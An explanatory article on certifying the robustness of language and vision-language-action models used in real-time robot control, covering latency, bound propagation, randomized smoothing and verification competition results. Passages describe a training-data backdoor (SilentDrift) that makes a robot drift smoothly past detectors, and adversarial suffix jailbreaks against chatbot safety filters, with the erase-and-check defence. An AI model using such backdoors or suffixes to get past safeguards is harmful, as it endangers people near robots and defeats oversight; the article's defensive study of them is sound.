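# Certified Robustness for Language Models in Real-Time Control Loops

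## What does a language model do in a control loop, and what would it mean to certify it?

Research on certified robustness seeks proofs, called robustness certificates, that a machine-learning model's output keeps a specified property for every input change in a specified set. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a label, and where a minute's delay has no physical consequences. Language models are now also used in machines that move, such as robot arms, drones and experimental cars. There the input is an instruction, often with a stream of camera images, and the output is eventually converted into motor torque and has to arrive on time. How much of the earlier theory carries over depends on what the model does in the machine and on exactly what the proof would cover.

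### The loop and its deadline

A feedback control loop consists of a machine, sensors that measure its state, and a controller that compares the measurements with a goal and computes a command. The machine responds, and the cycle repeats. Cruise control, for example, measures a car's speed, compares it with the setting, and adjusts the throttle many times a second. The time between successive commands is the control period, which is also the deadline for computing each command.

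A research robot arm from the German firm Franka Robotics shows how strict that deadline can be. According to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*, an external computer can send the arm torque, position or velocity commands 1,000 times a second and receives joint measurements at the same rate. The network round trip, the control program and the arm's own processing must therefore all fit within a control period of one millisecond. The company's *Minimum system and network requirements* states that the arm drops packets that arrive late, so even a correct command has no effect if it misses the deadline. If the dropped packet held a motion command, the arm extrapolates from its previous waypoints at constant acceleration; if it held a torque command, the arm repeats the last torque it received. After 20 dropped packets in a row, the arm stops.

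Robots usually nest several such loops. Bihler (2019), in *Robotic Demands to On Board Data Processing*, gives typical rates of 20,000 to 100,000 cycles a second for the loop that drives each motor, 500 to 10,000 for the loop that controls each joint, and 500 to 3,000 for the loop that controls the hand's position in space. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which extend a language model to map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions, are much slower. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) reports that most run at 3 to 10 cycles a second, while industrial robot controllers require 500 or more. A language model in a robot therefore sits above the fast loops and sends them input.

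Late commands do harm at this slower level too, even though nothing discards them. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three VLA models on tasks with moving targets, mainly in simulation, and added controlled delays between image and action. With targets moving at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. The target moves only one centimetre in that time. The models succeed almost every time when the target stands still, but each comparison holds the target's speed fixed, so the drop is due to the delay. Wen and colleagues explain that the image is out of date by the time the model has finished computing, which hurts tasks that need precision, and that if the robot pauses while it waits, tasks that need continuous motion suffer.

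### Four places for a language model

A language model can play several roles in a machine, some closer to the motors than others. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in networked and physical control systems, distinguishes four such roles and orders them by how tightly each couples the model to the fast loop.

The interpreter is the role most loosely tied to the control loop. Here the model turns a request, a log or a description into a formal statement of a goal or a state, and conventional software does the rest. In LLM+P, for example, a language model translates a planning problem from ordinary language into a formal representation, and a classical solver finds the plan. This happens before anything moves, so engineers can take as long as they like to check the result. If the translation is wrong, however, even a correct solver will return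 a valid plan for the wrong problem.

While the machine runs, a supervisor changes only the settings of another controller, such as target values, limits, gains or operating mode. LanguageMPC applies this to driving. Its inner controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future motion against an objective and a set of constraints, and the language model's decisions adjust the parameters of that optimisation. In the general scheme that Du and Chan describe, new settings arrive every few seconds or minutes, and the inner controller keeps the old ones in between. If a call to the model fails, the old settings stay in force.

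As a planner, the model breaks a task into steps. In SayCan, an early Google system, a language model proposes skills for a robot. A learned value function estimates which of them can succeed from the robot's current situation, and the system keeps only those. The planner works on a time scale of seconds.

A language model is most tightly coupled to the control loop when it serves as the policy, so that its output is the action itself. The standard example is RT-2, also from Google. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), its developers took a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters, trained it jointly on web data and robot demonstrations, and treated robot actions as additional tokens in its vocabulary. It works on a sub-second time scale and, according to Du and Chan, comes with essentially no formal guarantee.

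One robot can use models in more than one of these roles. π0.7, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, turns short instructions such as "open the fridge door" into motion. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that a second model with the same architecture can write those instructions from a broad task such as cleaning the kitchen. The first model is a policy and the second is a planner, so a proof about one would not cover the other.

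Du and Chan's main claim is that guarantees weaken steadily as the coupling tightens, and their mathematics shows why one might expect this. Let θ be the settings that a supervising language model passes to the inner controller, θ* the ideal settings, and δ the model's error:

θ = θ* + δ, with P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε).

The inequality means that errors larger than ε occur with probability at most β(ε). If the controller's command changes by at most L per unit change in its settings, the error shifts the command by at most L‖δ‖. Suppose the inner loop is also input-to-state stable, meaning that a limited disturbance pushes the machine only a limited distance from its intended motion. Then a limited error by the language model produces a limited deviation, whatever the error was about.

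Du and Chan expressly present this as a design template, not a theorem, and the caution is warranted. Someone still has to establish the bound β, and the survey reports that the neighbouring literature lacks a characterisation of the language model's error with a stability analysis built on it. The assumption about L also fits some settings better than others, because a target speed can be slightly off while an operating mode is either right or wrong.

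Even so, the template explains the ordering. A checker examines an interpreter's output for errors before the machine starts. A supervisor's errors pass through a controller that engineers have separately proved stable. A policy's output is the target that the motors follow. A fast loop still runs underneath and may track that target with proven accuracy, but accurate tracking doesn't protect a person whose hand is at the target.

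### From camera image to action chunk

VLA models fill the policy role. Li and colleagues describe three components that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder converts each camera image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch of the image. A language backbone, a large transformer like those behind chatbots, processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction and, in many systems, the robot's joint positions. An action decoder turns the result into commands. RT-2 and the open-source model OpenVLA decode actions as discrete tokens, one after another, which is slow when an action has many dimensions. Other models predict continuous values in a single pass.

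The π0 family uses a third method, flow matching. The decoder starts from random noise of the same shape as the desired output and refines it in a few steps. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write each step as

A ← A + (1/n) · v(A, o, τ),

where A is the current draft of the actions, o the observation, v a learned neural network, n the number of steps, and τ a counter that runs from 0 to 1. Because the starting noise is random, two calls on identical images can yield different motions. Anyone who wants to prove something about "the output" first has to decide whether that means one draw or the whole distribution.

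π0.7 has a backbone of 4 billion parameters and a decoder of 860 million. It takes up to four camera views, with some recent history, and produces 50 future actions in five refinement steps. The sequence from one policy query (one call to the model) is called an action chunk. Ai and colleagues execute 15 or 25 of the 50 actions before switching to a new chunk. That is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion on most of their robots, which take 50 actions a second, and 0.75 or 1.25 seconds on a heavier pair of arms that takes 20 actions a second. Beneath the model, a simple controller pulls each joint towards its target position and damps the movement. Other systems make similar choices. *ω-0* (2026) describes a model for humanoid robots that takes about 0.14 seconds per call, and the robot executes 8 of the 25 predicted actions before taking a new image.

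Chunks make motion smooth and give the next call time to finish, but every action in a chunk is based on the same image. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which a call takes 100 milliseconds and actions follow one another every 20 milliseconds. The first action is based on an image 100 milliseconds old, the next on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on. A robot that executes 50 actions a second can therefore look highly responsive while working from an image a quarter of a second old. The fast loop still uses force and position feedback during this time, but new camera images don't affect the plan until the next chunk. Li and colleagues treat this gap as a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

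The way chunks are joined also matters. Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to a two-armed robot running π0.5, an earlier model in the family. Two variants of a common smoothing method, which averages overlapping chunks, made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Their own method freezes the actions that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready and fits the new chunk to them. It lost no performance under the same delays. Because the underlying model was the same in both cases, a proof about the model alone would have applied equally whether or not the arms oscillated.

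### The four parts of a certificate

A robustness certificate has four parts: an input, a threat model, a property and a confidence. Write x for the input, S(x) for the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, f for the model and φ for the property. The certificate is then a proof that

φ(f(x′)) holds for every x′ in S(x),

either exactly or with a stated confidence.

Suppose the input is one camera frame and the instruction "pass me the screwdriver". The threat model allows every frame in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 2 steps out of 255. The property is that the gripper's commanded speed stays below 0.25 metres a second, and the confidence is 99.9%. Changing any of these four produces a different claim, which needs its own proof.

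An ordinary certificate of this kind applies to only one input. The next frame is a different x, and the proof for the previous frame does not transfer to it. The threat model is the set of changes that an attacker or the environment is assumed able to make, such as small shifts in pixel values, synonyms in place of words, or a printed patch in the scene. When the set has an adjustable size, the certified radius at an input is the largest size for which the certificate holds. The certificate does not cover changes outside the set, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover moving a tool to the other side of the table.

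Many certificates establish stability, meaning that the output stays the same as it was on the unaltered input, but a stable output can still be wrong. If a model confuses a hand with a screwdriver on the clean image, the certificate guarantees the same confusion on every altered image it covers. This also limits how far a certificate could fill the gap in Du and Chan's template, where δ is the distance between the model's output and the ideal output. A proof about altered inputs bounds the distance between two outputs of the same model, but it doesn't bound the model's error on the clean input.

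Some certification methods prove their result outright. Others, such as randomized smoothing, run the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and infer the guarantee from how strongly the outputs agree. Because the samples are random, this inference can be wrong. A confidence of 99.9% means that the procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a false certificate. A true certificate holds for every altered input it covers, not just for 999 out of 1,000 of them.

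That "all" separates certification from testing against attacks. In a test, researchers search S(x) for an input that breaks the property. Finding one proves that the model is not robust there, but if they find none, a different method or a larger budget might still find one. The sets are far too large to search completely. π0.7 resizes each camera image to 448 by 448 pixels, which with three colour channels makes 602,112 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, the count of possible images has roughly 287,000 digits. Over a collection of test inputs, the share that survives the attacks is therefore an upper bound on the share that is truly robust, and the share with a valid certificate is a lower bound. Both bounds can be far from the true share.

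Experience with VLA models gives a reason to take the gap seriously. Li and colleagues describe SilentDrift, an attack that corrupts a model's training data so that a trigger later makes the robot drift off course within a chunk. The drift has zero velocity and acceleration at its start and end, and this smooth motion evaded detectors that look for physically implausible movement. A detector with a perfect record against jerky disturbances would have offered little protection. A certificate against altered images would not have helped either, unless its threat model covered the trigger. Testing still has one advantage, which is that it can cover the whole robot, with its cameras, delays and joints, including changes that nobody knows how to write down as a set, while a proof covers only what its four parts describe.

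The word "certified" has two other meanings in this field that are easily confused with the one above. Du and Chan call an inner loop certified when there is a control-theoretic proof about the machine's motion, for example that it never leaves a safe set of states. Safety filters, which correct a proposed command before it reaches the motors, rely on proofs of this kind. In law and industry, certification is a decision by a regulator or assessment body that a product meets a standard. A product can be approved on the basis of tests and documents without a robustness certificate, and even strong robustness certificates for a model don't guarantee approval of the machine that uses it.

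### A running example

A hypothetical robot arm works at a bench beside a person, handing over tools and parts. Its policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The arm's software queries the policy 5 times a second, so the policy's control period is 200 milliseconds, and each call takes 100 milliseconds. A lower-level motor controller issues a command every millisecond, or 200 for each policy query.

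These numbers are ordinary. Five queries a second is within the typical range for VLA models, which is 3 to 10. Black and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds for a plain call to π0.5 and 97 milliseconds with their method for joining chunks, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds for the network. Larger or less optimised models take longer. The same paper cites a best result of 321 milliseconds for a version of OpenVLA that its developers had tuned for speed.

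Suppose further that actions follow one another every 20 milliseconds and that the arm keeps moving on its old chunk while the model computes the new one. Each chunk then supplies ten actions. The image they are based on is 100 milliseconds old when the first action starts and 280 milliseconds old when the last one starts. If the person reaches across the bench at one metre a second, the hand is 10 centimetres from where the camera recorded it at the start of the first action and 28 centimetres away at the start of the last. The model's processor is free for 100 milliseconds in each period. If a certificate had to be computed there before the arm could use the chunk, its running time would add to each delay.

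## How is a robustness certificate computed for a neural network?

A threat model contains too many inputs to test one at a time, so researchers use two main methods to certify networks. The first passes the whole set of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits on the outputs. The second, randomized smoothing, infers a limit from the network's outputs on noisy copies of one input. The two methods suit models of very different sizes, largely because the first requires every weight in the network, while the second requires only its outputs.

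### Bounds by hand

Bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x = 1 and y = 0.5, and the threat model lets each of them move by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x − y),

where ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is h₁ − h₂, and the property to prove is that it stays below 1.3.

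Since x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, the sum x + y lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the difference x − y between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is therefore at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 and at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. The upper limit exceeds 1.3, so the proof fails.

The property is still true, because with both neurons active the output equals (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval calculation paired a large x in one neuron with a small x in the other, although both neurons receive the same x. The calculated range may be too wide, but it always contains the true one. Verification researchers call a method sound if it errs only in this direction. The same arithmetic would have been a valid proof if the limit had been 1.5.

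The slack grows with depth. Suppose the network has more layers of the same kind, each outputting the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with constants added to keep every value positive. Every two layers, the true range of each value doubles while the computed interval quadruples, so after 20 layers the intervals are 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as wide as the true ranges. Real networks don't repeat one pattern so neatly, but their interval bounds lose precision for the same reason.

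A better representation records where each value came from. A zonotope, for example, represents every value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms. Here x = 1 + 0.1e₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.1e₂, with e₁ and e₂ anywhere between −1 and 1. Then h₁ = 1.5 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and h₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ cancels e₁ and leaves 1 + 0.2e₂, which gives the exact range. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces zonotopes to 2005 work on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and dates their first use on neural networks to 2018.

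Zonotopes also lose precision when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU has a kink at 0, and the verifier has to enclose the graph between straight lines. At an input of 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the enclosure allows anything up to 0.5. The verifier can remove this slack by splitting the problem into a negative case and a positive case, because ReLU is a straight line in each. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes zonotopes with added linear constraints, which tighten the enclosure and can also record such splits.

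Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, turns a loose method into an exact one. Given enough time, it either proves the property of a ReLU network or finds an input that violates it. It can be very slow, since 30 undecided neurons can mean more than a billion cases, and probably no algorithm can avoid slow worst cases. One benchmark in the field's annual competition encodes 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so an exact verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

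### Why attention is harder

Language models rely on attention layers, in which each token (a word or word fragment) collects information from the others. The layer computes weights that sum to one and uses them to average the tokens' values. Suppose two tokens both have the value 1, and each weight can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The average is always exactly 1, but plain intervals give a range from 0.8 to 1.2 because they don't account for the weights summing to one. In a real model, the weights are computed by multiplying quantities that all depend on the input and then taking exponentials. The layer then multiplies the weights by values that also depend on the input, so uncertainties multiply rather than add as they would in an ordinary layer.

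Bounds that require less computation run into the same obstacle. They use each layer's Lipschitz constant, the most the layer can magnify a change in its input, and multiply these constants to get a limit for the whole network. In *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) note that this product grows exponentially with depth unless designers restrict the layers, and that standard self-attention has no finite constant because its scores grow with the square of the input. Redesigned attention layers have a finite constant, but for the variant Delattre and Cao cite, the bound still grows as N log N with the number of tokens N. They consider such bounds vacuous for thousands of tokens.

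### How large a network can researchers verify?

The best public record of how verification tools perform is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which runs them on the same problems under fixed time limits. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, won in both 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives its 2026 results on six of the benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues (2026).

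| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time limit per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes (average) |
| Residual networks for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 seconds |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
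| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
| Classifier of sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 seconds |
| Quadrotor controller with its dynamics | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 27 seconds (average) |

VGG16 shows that size alone doesn't rule out a proof. Some of its 18 properties allow changes to a single pixel, others to all 150,528 numbers in the image. But VGG16 is a plain stack of convolutions and ReLUs. The vision transformers, which use attention, are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 properties undecided, with each pixel value allowed to change by one step out of 255. To make verification tractable, the benchmark limits these models to two or three layers and replaces the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The resulting models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

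The designers removed the properties that were easy to prove and those that an attack could break, so these shares don't estimate how robust the transformers are. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, but this result is hard to interpret because the filtering left almost no false properties that could expose a false proof. ACT also incurred ten penalties elsewhere in the competition for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

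The competition does include larger networks with attention, but their inputs can change in fewer ways. One benchmark mixes convolutional networks and vision transformers with up to 68 million parameters, and its inputs vary in only five dimensions. The leading tools settled 20 of its 21 properties. Another benchmark tests whether an indoor image classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, which is much closer to what a robot needs. The leading tools settled 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements are on the order of 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees.

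The VLA model π0.7 has nearly 5 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as VGG16 and 64,000 times as many as the larger of the two small transformers. Even the smallest GPT-2, released in 2019, is too large to verify as a whole, although it has about 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to GPT-2 and to four newer models with one to two billion parameters. They worked one layer at a time because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They bounded the difference between each layer's computation and that of a simpler stand-in network, over a set of internal values that they built separately for each layer. This is progress on language models, but it proves nothing about the text a model will produce. The limit may change, since Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a September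 2026 preprint that aims to verify large GPT models.

The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem. Its designers used a language model to turn sentences and their paraphrases into vectors, drew a box around each group of vectors, and asked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that made the vectors.

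Exact verification has become much faster since researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, when some properties took days and some runs never finished. Three competition tools now settle all 186 properties within the two-minute limit, and the winner usually needs a few seconds at most. Much of their success comes from splitting. A deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

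Training a network with verification in mind also helps, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Ladner and colleagues describe what they call state-of-the-art classifiers trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, the better-certified of two networks was certified correct on 35.5% of images and classified 57.2% of clean images correctly. For changes of up to 2 steps, the best certified share was 66.0%, from a network with 83.5% clean accuracy. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 properties were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

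A proof can also be wrong because of a bug in the software that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 table, including α,β-CROWN, received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN received only one. Some of these penalties were for badly formatted counterexamples, not false proofs. The runner-up, vibecheck, received none. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network computes with finite precision. The organisers eventually want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

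### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It uses the original classifier f to build a new one, called the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs f on them, and returns the most common label. If that label has a large majority, a small shift of the input can't change the result.

The noise is Gaussian, which means that each number in the input receives an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ. Delattre and Cao set out the guarantee in the form that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019:

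R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

p_A is the probability that f returns the leading label A on a noisy copy of the input, and p_B is the probability that it returns the runner-up. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value with a fraction p of the distribution below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. R is the certified radius, which means the smoothed classifier still returns A after any change to the input with Euclidean length less than R.

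The formula follows from a geometric argument. The noisy copies of an input form a cloud around it, and moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probability of label A can't fall arbitrarily fast. In the worst case, the boundary of A is a flat surface at right angles to the movement. A shift of d then lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by d/σ, and no arrangement of labels can lower it by more. By the same argument, Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by at most d/σ. The gap between the two therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so the runner-up B can't become as probable as A before d reaches σ/2 times the original gap, which is the formula. The argument uses no facts about f, so it applies to a network of any size.

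However, p_A is not known exactly, and the number of samples limits how large a value can be justified. If the true probability of A is p, the chance that all n samples return A is pⁿ. When all of them do, solving pⁿ = 0.001 gives the lowest plausible p_A at an error level of 0.001. With 100 samples, p_A is at least 0.933, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.067, and the formula gives R ≈ 1.5σ. The radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000, and 3.8σ with 100,000, where p_A is at least 0.99993. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 100,000 therefore makes the radius about two and a half times as large.

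That is the best case. If only 90% of 100,000 samples agree, the radius is about 1.3σ, and further sampling adds almost nothing because the model's consistency under noise is now the limit. Raising σ can enlarge the radius, but stronger noise hides more of the image, so the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues introduced a popular remedy that cleans each noisy copy with an off-the-shelf diffusion model before passing it to an off-the-shelf classifier. Neither model needs retraining, and the guarantee holds for the combination. Delattre and Cao put the usual sampling effort at 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input, which is a serious problem for systems with deadlines. But the image results they show reach radii of about 3, compared with about 0.5 for methods based on Lipschitz constants.

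A Euclidean radius that sounds large can allow only tiny changes to each pixel value when the whole image changes. If each of the 602,112 numbers in one of π0.7's camera images changes by 2 steps out of 255, as in the screwdriver example, the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 6.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 unanimous samples would require a σ of about 1.6, so the typical noise on each pixel value would exceed the whole range from black to white. A more workable σ of 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.95. That covers an almost complete change to a single number, but less than a third of a step per number if the change is spread evenly over the image. Adding a decimal to a word makes no sense, so for text, researchers replace the Gaussian noise with random changes to the words.

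### What each route proves

Bound propagation and branch and bound give guarantees for the original network, with no sampling error. Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for the majority vote over noisy inputs. If a developer certifies the vote but deploys the original network, with one call and no noise, the certificate does not cover the deployed system.

The two methods also differ in the region they can cover. A smoothing certificate covers a ball around one input. Bound propagation can start from any set the verifier can represent, such as every aircraft position within a given range, so it can prove a rule over a whole region of states. This is less useful for images, because nobody can write down "all pictures in which a hand is near the gripper" as a set of pixel ranges, so in practice both kinds of certificate cover only the neighborhood of a particular image.

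Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast these local certificates with global robustness, which requires that any two inputs closer than ε receive the same label unless the model abstains on one of them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts zonotopes to verify this harder property. Cullen and colleagues also describe a smoothed classifier that gives every input the same label and so is certified everywhere, an extreme case of output that is stable but wrong. They add that developers should restrict access to certificates, because an attacker who sees them learns where not to look for adversarial examples.

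### Controllers verified together with the machine

For small neural controllers, researchers can prove that the machine stays safe as it moves. This takes more than verifying the network, as the standard example of a safety-critical network, ACAS Xu, illustrates. It consists of 45 networks that take five numbers describing two aircraft and output turning advice for one of them. The competition checks whether the advice obeys certain rules over ranges of those numbers. Its proofs don't cover whether the aircraft then miss each other, which depends on how they fly after the advice. Kaulen and colleagues call this kind of check open-loop. A closed-loop check adds the dynamics, the equations for how the machine's state changes in response to each command, and might show, for example, that a car keeps a safe distance over a given period.

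Two of the competition's benchmarks include the dynamics. In one, a neural network controls a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and whose state is six numbers. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a value that works like stored energy. If that value falls at every step, the quadrotor can't drift outwards and has to settle towards its target. The designers combine the controller, dynamics and Lyapunov function into a single network, so an ordinary verifier can check the condition for every state in a ring-shaped region. The two leading tools resolved all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12.

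The other benchmark, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. A small network marks which states are safe, and the verifier must show, across the whole bounded state space, that every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller's next command from any such state leads to another state marked safe. If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there at every later step, because the second condition applies again after each step. The verifier therefore doesn't need to simulate future steps. Three tools settled all 12 cases and found counterexamples in half of them, so a safety function produced by training can't be assumed correct.

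Language models have no guarantee of this form. Even for these small systems the guarantee is conditional, because a proof about a model of the dynamics applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. In the quadrotor benchmark, that model is itself a small network trained to approximate the equations of flight.

Cameras make the step to a VLA model much harder, because the verifier then also needs a model of what the camera would show in each state. Another benchmark, in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, places an image-generating network in front of the controller. The combined network takes four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for everything else that varies in the scene. The leading tools settled all 60 properties, each of which requires the controller's output to stay close to a linear formula. Such a bound makes the controller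 easier to analyse together with the aircraft's motion, but it covers only images that the generator can produce. Two numbers may describe the rest of a taxiway scene tolerably well, but a workbench with loose tools and a person's moving hands would need far more.

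## What can be certified today about a language model's response to altered input?

Bound propagation does not yet scale to full-size language models, so existing certificates for these models come from running them on altered versions of an input. For text, those alterations have to differ from the Gaussian noise that suits images.

### From noise to missing words

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are arbitrary, so a small shift doesn't lead to a similar word. If "slowly" is number 4,000, number 4,001 may be "Tuesday". Researchers can instead add the noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. But a certificate for small shifts of those vectors typically doesn't cover even one inserted, deleted or substituted word, as Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel*.

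Instead of adding noise, methods for text usually hide words at random by deleting them, masking them, or replacing them with synonyms. The smoothed classifier then takes a vote over many copies of the text altered this way. This works because two texts that differ in only a few words often produce exactly the same copy once most of their words are gone.

Take a 20-word instruction: "Pick up the small red screwdriver from the left tray and slowly hand it to the person at the bench." Suppose that an attacker changes "slowly" to "quickly", and that each copy keeps five randomly chosen words. The changed word is absent from a copy with probability 15/20, or 0.75. Whenever it is absent, the copy is the same for both instructions, and so is the model's answer. If the attacker changes r words and each copy keeps k, the chance that a copy avoids all of the changed words is

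ρ = C(20 − r, k) / C(20, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Words kept | 1 changed | 2 changed | 3 changed | 4 changed | 5 changed | 6 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the worst case, every copy that contains a changed word switches its answer. The leading label's share of the vote can then fall by at most 1 − ρ, and a rival's share can rise by at most the same amount. The result is therefore certain to stand if

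p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ),

where p_A and p_B are again the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up. The left side can't exceed 1, so a certificate is impossible unless ρ is above one half. With five words kept, the method can certify at most two changed words, and with two possible labels it needs about 95% of the vote to do so. With two words kept, it can reach five. With ten kept, it can't certify any.

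This limit also applies to longer texts. If each copy keeps a tenth of the words, ρ is at most 0.9 to the power r, which falls below one half at the seventh changed word. The certificate can therefore cover at most six changed words, whether the text has 50 words or 5,000. A developer who wants a useful radius has to hide most of the text and still get the right answer from the rest. Five words kept from the example might be "red tray hand the bench", which may be enough to judge the request harmless, but not to carry it out.

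The certificate also covers every replacement, including "right" for "left". This is desirable if the label is "harmful" or "harmless", because an attacker shouldn't be able to flip it with one word. But if the label is the tray to use, an answer that ignores the change is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they call the number of edits a syntactic surrogate for whether the meaning has stayed the same.

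### Erasing what an attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificate designed for safety attacks on chatbots. In these attacks, someone appends a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request to make a model comply when it would otherwise have refused. The paper's defence, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the model. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit d. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, rather than taking a vote among them.

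The proof takes one step. Suppose that the attacker appended 12 tokens and d is 20. One of the versions that the filter reads has exactly those 12 tokens removed, so it is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the system also rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the 12 tokens were. For a random harmful prompt P and an appended string α, the theorem reads

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)] for every α of at most d tokens,

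where both functions return 1 for "harmful" and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over prompts.

The certified detection rate can therefore be found without running an attack, by measuring how often the filter recognises unaltered harmful prompts. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The system therefore detects at least 92% of those prompts under any suffix of up to 20 tokens, and the figure would be the same for 5 tokens or 50. False alarms increase with d, because every extra version gives the filter another chance to misjudge a harmless prompt. At 20 tokens, the system passed 94% of safe prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, caught all the harmful test prompts and passed 98% of the safe ones.

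Erase-and-check does well because it guards against only one kind of error, which is accepting a harmful prompt. It rejects a prompt if even one version is flagged, whereas a majority vote needs more than half of the versions to be flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens. However, erase-and-check offers no certificate against an attacker who wants a harmless prompt rejected. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to sabotage their own requests. That is fair for a person typing to a chatbot, but less so where someone else can add text to the model's input and would gain from a refusal.

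The filter must check many more versions of a prompt to cover more general attacks. Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to a 20-token request. If they are all at the end, the filter checks 21 versions. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, it checks about 600. If they are scattered, it must check every way of removing up to 20 of the 40 tokens, which gives more than 600 billion versions. Kumar and colleagues tested scattered attacks of at most three added tokens.

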